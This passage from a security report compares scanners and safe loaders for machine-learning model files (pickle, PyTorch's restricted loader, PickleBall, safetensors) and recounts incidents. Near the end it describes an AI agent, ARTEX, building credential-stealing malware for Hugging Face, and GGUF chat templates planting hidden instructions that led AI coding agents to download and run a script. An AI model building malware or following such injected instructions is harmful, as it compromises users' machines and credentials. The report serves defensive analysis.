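Ali and Case's ModelShield monitors a running model's system calls, so it doesn't depend on reading the file correctly. It can observe what a payload does, whatever function the payload calls and however its author packed it. It caught all 29 published evasions that Ali and Case tested it on, and raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models.

ModelShield also missed 37 of the 84 malicious models. In 23 cases, the payload ran but did nothing that ModelShield counts as harmful, and 16 of these only printed text. Another nine needed Windows or software that was not installed, four were faulty, and one contained no payload. Ali and Case say that none of these was a classification error, which is a fair description of the software, but a payload that needs a missing package would still work on a computer that has it. When they installed the missing packages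 for five of the models, ModelShield detected all five. A payload that runs only on a certain date or after a certain input could also escape detection.

ModelShield found 41 malicious models among 145,000. ModelScan detected 12 of them (29%) and picklescan 23 (56%). These low rates aren't surprising, because most of the models were evidently demonstrations by people looking for holes in scanners. Of the 41, 33 have "bypass", "poc" (for proof of concept) or "rce" (for remote code execution) in their names, and several names mention ModelScan or picklescan. One account uploaded nine of them. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real malware, and 35 had no downloads when ModelShield found them.

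No scanner on the hub had flagged one of the two real ones, the reverse shell from March 2026. The other was disguised as a small add-on for an existing model, and it collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers. Hugging Face's scanners had already flagged that one, and nobody had downloaded it. It was still on the hub in September 2026, as were 28 others of the 41.

An earlier survey also found a mixture of attacks and experiments. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues ran a system called MalHug on a copy of Hugging Face with 705,991 models. MalHug used Fickling and ModelScan as a first filter, then extracted the suspicious code and traced what it did with its data. It found 91 malicious models, of which 76 used pickle and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. Some were researchers' proofs of concept, but these can be hard to tell from attacks. One account had uploaded ten models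 "for research use" that opened working reverse shells to servers in several countries.

### Why the figures disagree

The first two rows of the table cover many of the same files, but their results differ widely. Ali and Case report that Fickling missed 82 of the 84 malicious models from PickleBall's collection. Qin and colleagues relabelled one of these models as harmless and kept the other 83, and their figures imply that Fickling missed one. Ali and Case say that the version of Fickling they used could not read PyTorch archives and crashed on some opcodes. A difference in the version or in how the tool was run could explain the gap.

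The two groups probably got different results for picklescan because they counted different things as alarms. Ali and Case report 16 false alarms on the 252 harmless models, while Qin and colleagues' totals imply about 95 on almost the same set. Qin and colleagues apparently counted "suspicious" imports as well as "dangerous" ones. This would also explain why picklescan missed no malicious models in their test but missed five in Ali and Case's.

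The studies also use different definitions of a malicious model. ModelShield ignores a payload that only prints a greeting, because it harms nobody, and DITTO with GPT-4.1-nano did the same in many of its 24 misses. Both benchmarks count these as errors. That seems the better rule for a hub, since a model has no need to run such a command and its author could easily replace it with a harmful one. But the rule makes ModelShield look worse at preventing damage than it is.

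### Is scanning worthwhile?

The main argument against relying on scanners is that attackers can use them too. picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling are free, so anyone can adjust a malicious file until it passes and then upload it. Liu and colleagues' results suggest this would not take long.

False alarms are the other problem, because malicious models are so rare. In Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models, four static scanners together flagged 565 to find the eight malicious ones, or about 70 flagged models for each malicious one. Even DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7% would produce roughly 2,500 false alarms across the approximately 363,000 pickle-based models that Zhao and colleagues counted on Hugging Face, where they had found 76 malicious pickle models. The actual number might be lower, because the 0.7% comes from PickleBench, which contains many harmless models that are unusually hard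 to judge.

Still, many attackers do not test or disguise their files. In Ali and Case's test on PickleBall's models, picklescan caught 79 of the 84 malicious files and ModelScan caught 75. Both scanners are also fast, with picklescan taking a median of 0.07 seconds per model and ModelScan 2.3 seconds, compared with 12.3 seconds for ModelShield. A hub can therefore scan every upload and rescan old files after each update to the denylist, which makes a bypass less useful once someone has reported it.

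Static scanners and ModelShield also tend to miss different files. In the check on 10,000 models, ModelShield detected only five of the eight malicious models that the static scanners had found. Two of the others crashed the loader before their payloads could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing more with it. In the larger survey, ModelShield found three models that ModelAudit, the best performer of the four static scanners, had failed to report because it hung while scanning them. Ali and Case recommend using both methods, and a hub that can spare the extra computing time has good reason to do so.

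## Restricted loading and safetensors

Scanners can miss dangerous functions that nobody thought to forbid. A restricted loader avoids this by letting a pickle file use only a short list of callables that ordinary models need.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

Setting `weights_only=True` switches on PyTorch's restricted loader. PyTorch says this loader allows only what a state dict of plain tensors needs, plus some other basic types. It differs from ordinary loading mainly in how it handles GLOBAL, the opcode that imports a callable by name. According to comments in PyTorch's source code, the loader looks the name up in a fixed dictionary instead of importing it. The dictionary holds tensor types, the functions that rebuild tensors, and a few other classes such as Python's ordered dictionary. A file that tried to call Python's `print` function would therefore fail at its first instruction,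 before anything ran. The loader also limits BUILD, which changes an object's state, to three types of object.

PyTorch introduced this loader in late 2022 but left it off by default for more than two years. In the forum post PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, the developers explained that ordinary loading was inherently unsafe and cited a recent attack on large computing clusters by an intern at the technology company ByteDance. They had warned users of the change since version 2.4 and made the loader the default in version 2.6. The newsletter Weekly Project News gives the release date as 29 January 2025. Kellas and colleagues put it in November 2024, which is too early.

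Researchers have found two serious flaws in the loader. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records that in version 2.5.1 and earlier, a model could run an attacker's code even when the user had turned on the `weights_only=True` protection. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw eleven weeks before OSV's entry appeared.

The second flaw affected the loader after it had become the default. According to *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a crafted file could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. A stricter allowlist would probably not have helped, because the fault was in how the loader handled the file. The fix is in version 2.10.0, which PyTorch (2026) announced on 21 January 2026, so anyone who relies on this loader needs at least that version. In July, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) reported in *ShadowPickle* what they believe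 is the first attack to evade PyTorch's current loader.

### The cost of a short allowlist

The loader also blocks many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files, and traced the callables in 1,426. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model needed a callable that was not on PyTorch's list. Users downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Together, the models needed only 36 callables missing from the list, many from major libraries such as NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers.

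When the loader rejects a file, PyTorch's error message lists two ways to continue. Users can turn the restriction off, which "will likely succeed" but may run an attacker's code, or add the missing callable to the allowlist. The message includes a warning to do either only if they trust the source. Adding one callable is much safer than turning the restriction off, but users have to know what an unfamiliar function can do.

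Users often don't see this message. Flair, a text-analysis library, has models that need callables that aren't on the list, so its maintainers turned off the restricted loader inside their own loading function. Kellas and colleagues found this while examining a Flair model with over a million downloads. Someone who loads that model through Flair gets no protection from PyTorch's default and may not know it.

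### PickleBall

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to generate an allowlist for each library automatically. It reads the library's source code, starting with the class of model the user expects to load. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, which tells pickle how to rebuild its objects, PickleBall permits the callable that the method returns and examines the types of that callable's arguments. Otherwise it permits the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this until it finds no new classes.

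PickleBall generates a list of callables that a file may import and a shorter list of those it may call. For YOLOv11, it permits 1,816 imports but only 61 calls. Generating the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, and maintainers could do it once for each release.

Reading source code cannot reveal everything a Python program will do. Some libraries add extra information to a model after creating it, such as details of the training run, and PickleBall may miss the types involved. It therefore replaces each forbidden import with a placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. This let it load 17 of the 18 Flair models in the test, most of which contained such extra information. PickleBall also guards against attacks that replace one of a model's methods, as Sleepy Pickle can, so that malicious code runs when the application later calls that method.

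PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models in Kellas and colleagues' collection and correctly loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones (79.8%). PyTorch's loader also blocked all 84 but loaded only 157 harmless models (62.3%). The differences come from a few libraries:

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by PyTorch's restricted loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
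| Flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |

Both overall percentages therefore depend heavily on how many YOLO models the researchers included. Without them, the success rate would be 96% for PickleBall and 83% for PyTorch's loader. Kellas and colleagues attribute most of the YOLO failures to models that refer to a callable by a shorter name than the library uses. That sounds fixable. A harder problem, according to Qin and colleagues, is that some YOLO models need `getattr`, which can also help an attacker.

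The perfect score on malicious models is less informative than it looks, because none of the models seems to have been designed to get past an allowlist. Kellas and colleagues took 82 of them from earlier scanner research and built the other two to get past scanners. An attacker who knew the list could try to do harm by combining permitted callables in unexpected ways. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but did not rule one out. PickleBall also required small manual edits to the source code of five of the 16 libraries.

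### The safetensors format

Safetensors needs no allowlist because the file cannot specify a callable. Hugging Face released the format in September 2022. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) describes a file as eight bytes that give the length of a header, followed by the header in JSON text and then binary data.

Suppose a model has a single tensor named "weight", with two rows of three numbers in the float32 format, which uses four bytes per number. The data takes up 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes, and the header could read:

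`{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

The offsets give the positions where the tensor starts and ends, counted from the beginning of the data. A second tensor of three numbers would need 12 bytes and would have the offsets 24 and 36. With only the first tensor and no padding, the whole file is 94 bytes long:

| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | The number 62, the length of the header |
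| 8 to 69 | The header |
| 70 to 93 | The six numbers |

To load the tensor, a program reads the header, finds the 24 bytes and treats them as six numbers in two rows. It never imports or calls anything that the file names. The word "weight" is only a label, and "F32" selects one of a fixed set of number types. The flaws in Keras's JSON-based format show that using JSON does not by itself make a format safe.

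The safetensors loader can still have bugs, like any program that reads untrusted files. But it does much less than a pickle machine, and simple checks catch many malformed files. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) gives a hard limit of 100 megabytes for the header. The loader also rejects a file if its tensors do not fill the data section exactly. Kellas and colleagues cite independent security audits as a reason to consider the format secure.

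The simple layout also lets a program read one tensor without loading the rest, or map the numbers directly from disk into memory without making another copy. But safetensors cannot store a model's architecture or any custom Python object, so the code that defines the model has to come from somewhere else.

### Who uses safetensors, and who still uses pickle

On 8 April 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository, though Hugging Face's two core maintainers still lead the project day to day. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), Luc Georges, one of the maintainers, and Lysandre Debut, Hugging Face's chief open source officer, called the move a step towards "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default".

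In August 2026, PyTorch's documentation still listed pickle as the default for both saving and loading. A developer who uses PyTorch's ordinary save function therefore produces a pickle file, even though safetensors is the default for distributing models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face said in April that it was working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch's core might use safetensors to save models.

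Estimates of how common pickle remains depend on which repositories researchers count. Kellas and colleagues' 44.9% covers popular repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues' 9.3% covers only recent ones.

The methods also differ, though this probably matters less. Kellas and colleagues identified pickle files by their extensions. Qin and colleagues did too, but then checked the files that had no valid scan result on Hugging Face. They excluded 580 of 10,125 suspected files, far too few to explain a fivefold difference.

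The 9.3% figure is a better guide to what developers publish now than to what people download. Kellas and colleagues counted 16,661 popular repositories in March 2025, and Qin and colleagues counted 10,023 newer ones. If all the older repositories had stayed popular and kept their files, roughly 32% of the combined total would contain pickle. Some have surely lost popularity or changed format, so the true share could be lower.

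Old pickle files are slow to disappear. Hugging Face offers a tool that converts a PyTorch model to safetensors and sends the repository's owner a request to add the new file. Casey and colleagues collected 43,596 of these requests and found that owners ignored most of them. Anyone can run the tool on any public repository, so some owners may have distrusted requests they hadn't asked for.

Accepting the request does not remove the old file either. Kellas and colleagues found that owners often keep the pickle version for older programs, and that repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. People who adapt newer language models also sometimes upload a pickle file of their training settings alongside the safetensors weights.

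### Altered weights and code outside the weights file

Safetensors prevents a weights file from running code when someone loads it, but the weights can still be harmful. An attacker could edit a model's weights to make it repeat a false claim, like the one about bleach in Trail of Bits' demonstration, and publish the result as an ordinary safetensors file.

A repository can also contain Python files. Most models use code from an installed library such as Hugging Face's Transformers, but the author of an unusual model may supply the code for it. If the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, Transformers runs that code before it reads any weights, so the format of the weights cannot prevent an attack through those files.

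An attacker used this route on 24 November 2026. JFrog discovered the campaign and attributes it with high confidence to ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). Criminals had already used ARTEX agents to steal passwords and signing certificates, according to the security company Check Point (Ofonagoro, *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates*, 2026). No one has identified the person directing the agent in the Hugging Face campaign.

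The agent uploaded a fake Llama model containing Python code that stole passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds later, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The code worked, posting the agent's own OpenAI key and database password to a Hugging Face repository. JFrog got much of its evidence about who had made the model from that mistake.

The first upload also carried the payload in two pickle files, which PyTorch's restricted loader would have blocked. Five hours later, the same account published a second model that contained Python code but no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it because the site's pickle scanners had nothing to inspect. The company disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

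ThreatRoundup advises never setting `trust_remote_code=True` without first reading the Python files. Leaving it off is sensible, but it only works if the library enforces the setting. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in Diffusers, a library for image-generating models, that let a malicious repository run code anyway. PyTorch has tightened torch.hub, a similar feature that downloads models together with their code. It used to only warn users before running code from an untrusted repository, but now asks them to confirm, according to PyTorch's release notes in *pypi torch 2.11.0*.

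### Chat templates

GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer, stores weights and descriptive data in a single file. The file usually includes a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that many programs run the template in a restricted engine with no access to Python. But the template still controls what the model reads and can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

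Düzgün, who writes for the security site Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day. Three targeted AI coding agents. When a user typed a certain phrase, the model's template gave the agent an instruction to download and run a script. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the phrase was "What is", so almost anyone who used the model would have triggered the instruction.

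The other two models had a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely hidden after the last tensor. Programs that load GGUF files ignore anything there, so the hidden program did nothing by itself. On 26 November, the attacker changed the templates so that the models would begin each answer with a command for the user to run. The command extracted and started the hidden program.

The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is an overstatement. Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person can download a model several times. The two models with the hidden program had 1,946 of the downloads, and most of these probably came before the attacker changed the templates. Even after the change, the user had to copy and run the command. The other three models could do this kind of damage only through an agent with permission to run commands. Five models in 3.27 million is a tiny proportion, although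 the scan could detect only the tricks it recognized.

Safetensors would have prevented part of this attack, because its loader rejects files with extra bytes at the end. It would not have stopped the hidden instructions, because safetensors models also come with chat templates, which are stored in a separate file. Users who check a repository should download the exact version they checked, because the owner can replace a harmless template or Python file at any time.
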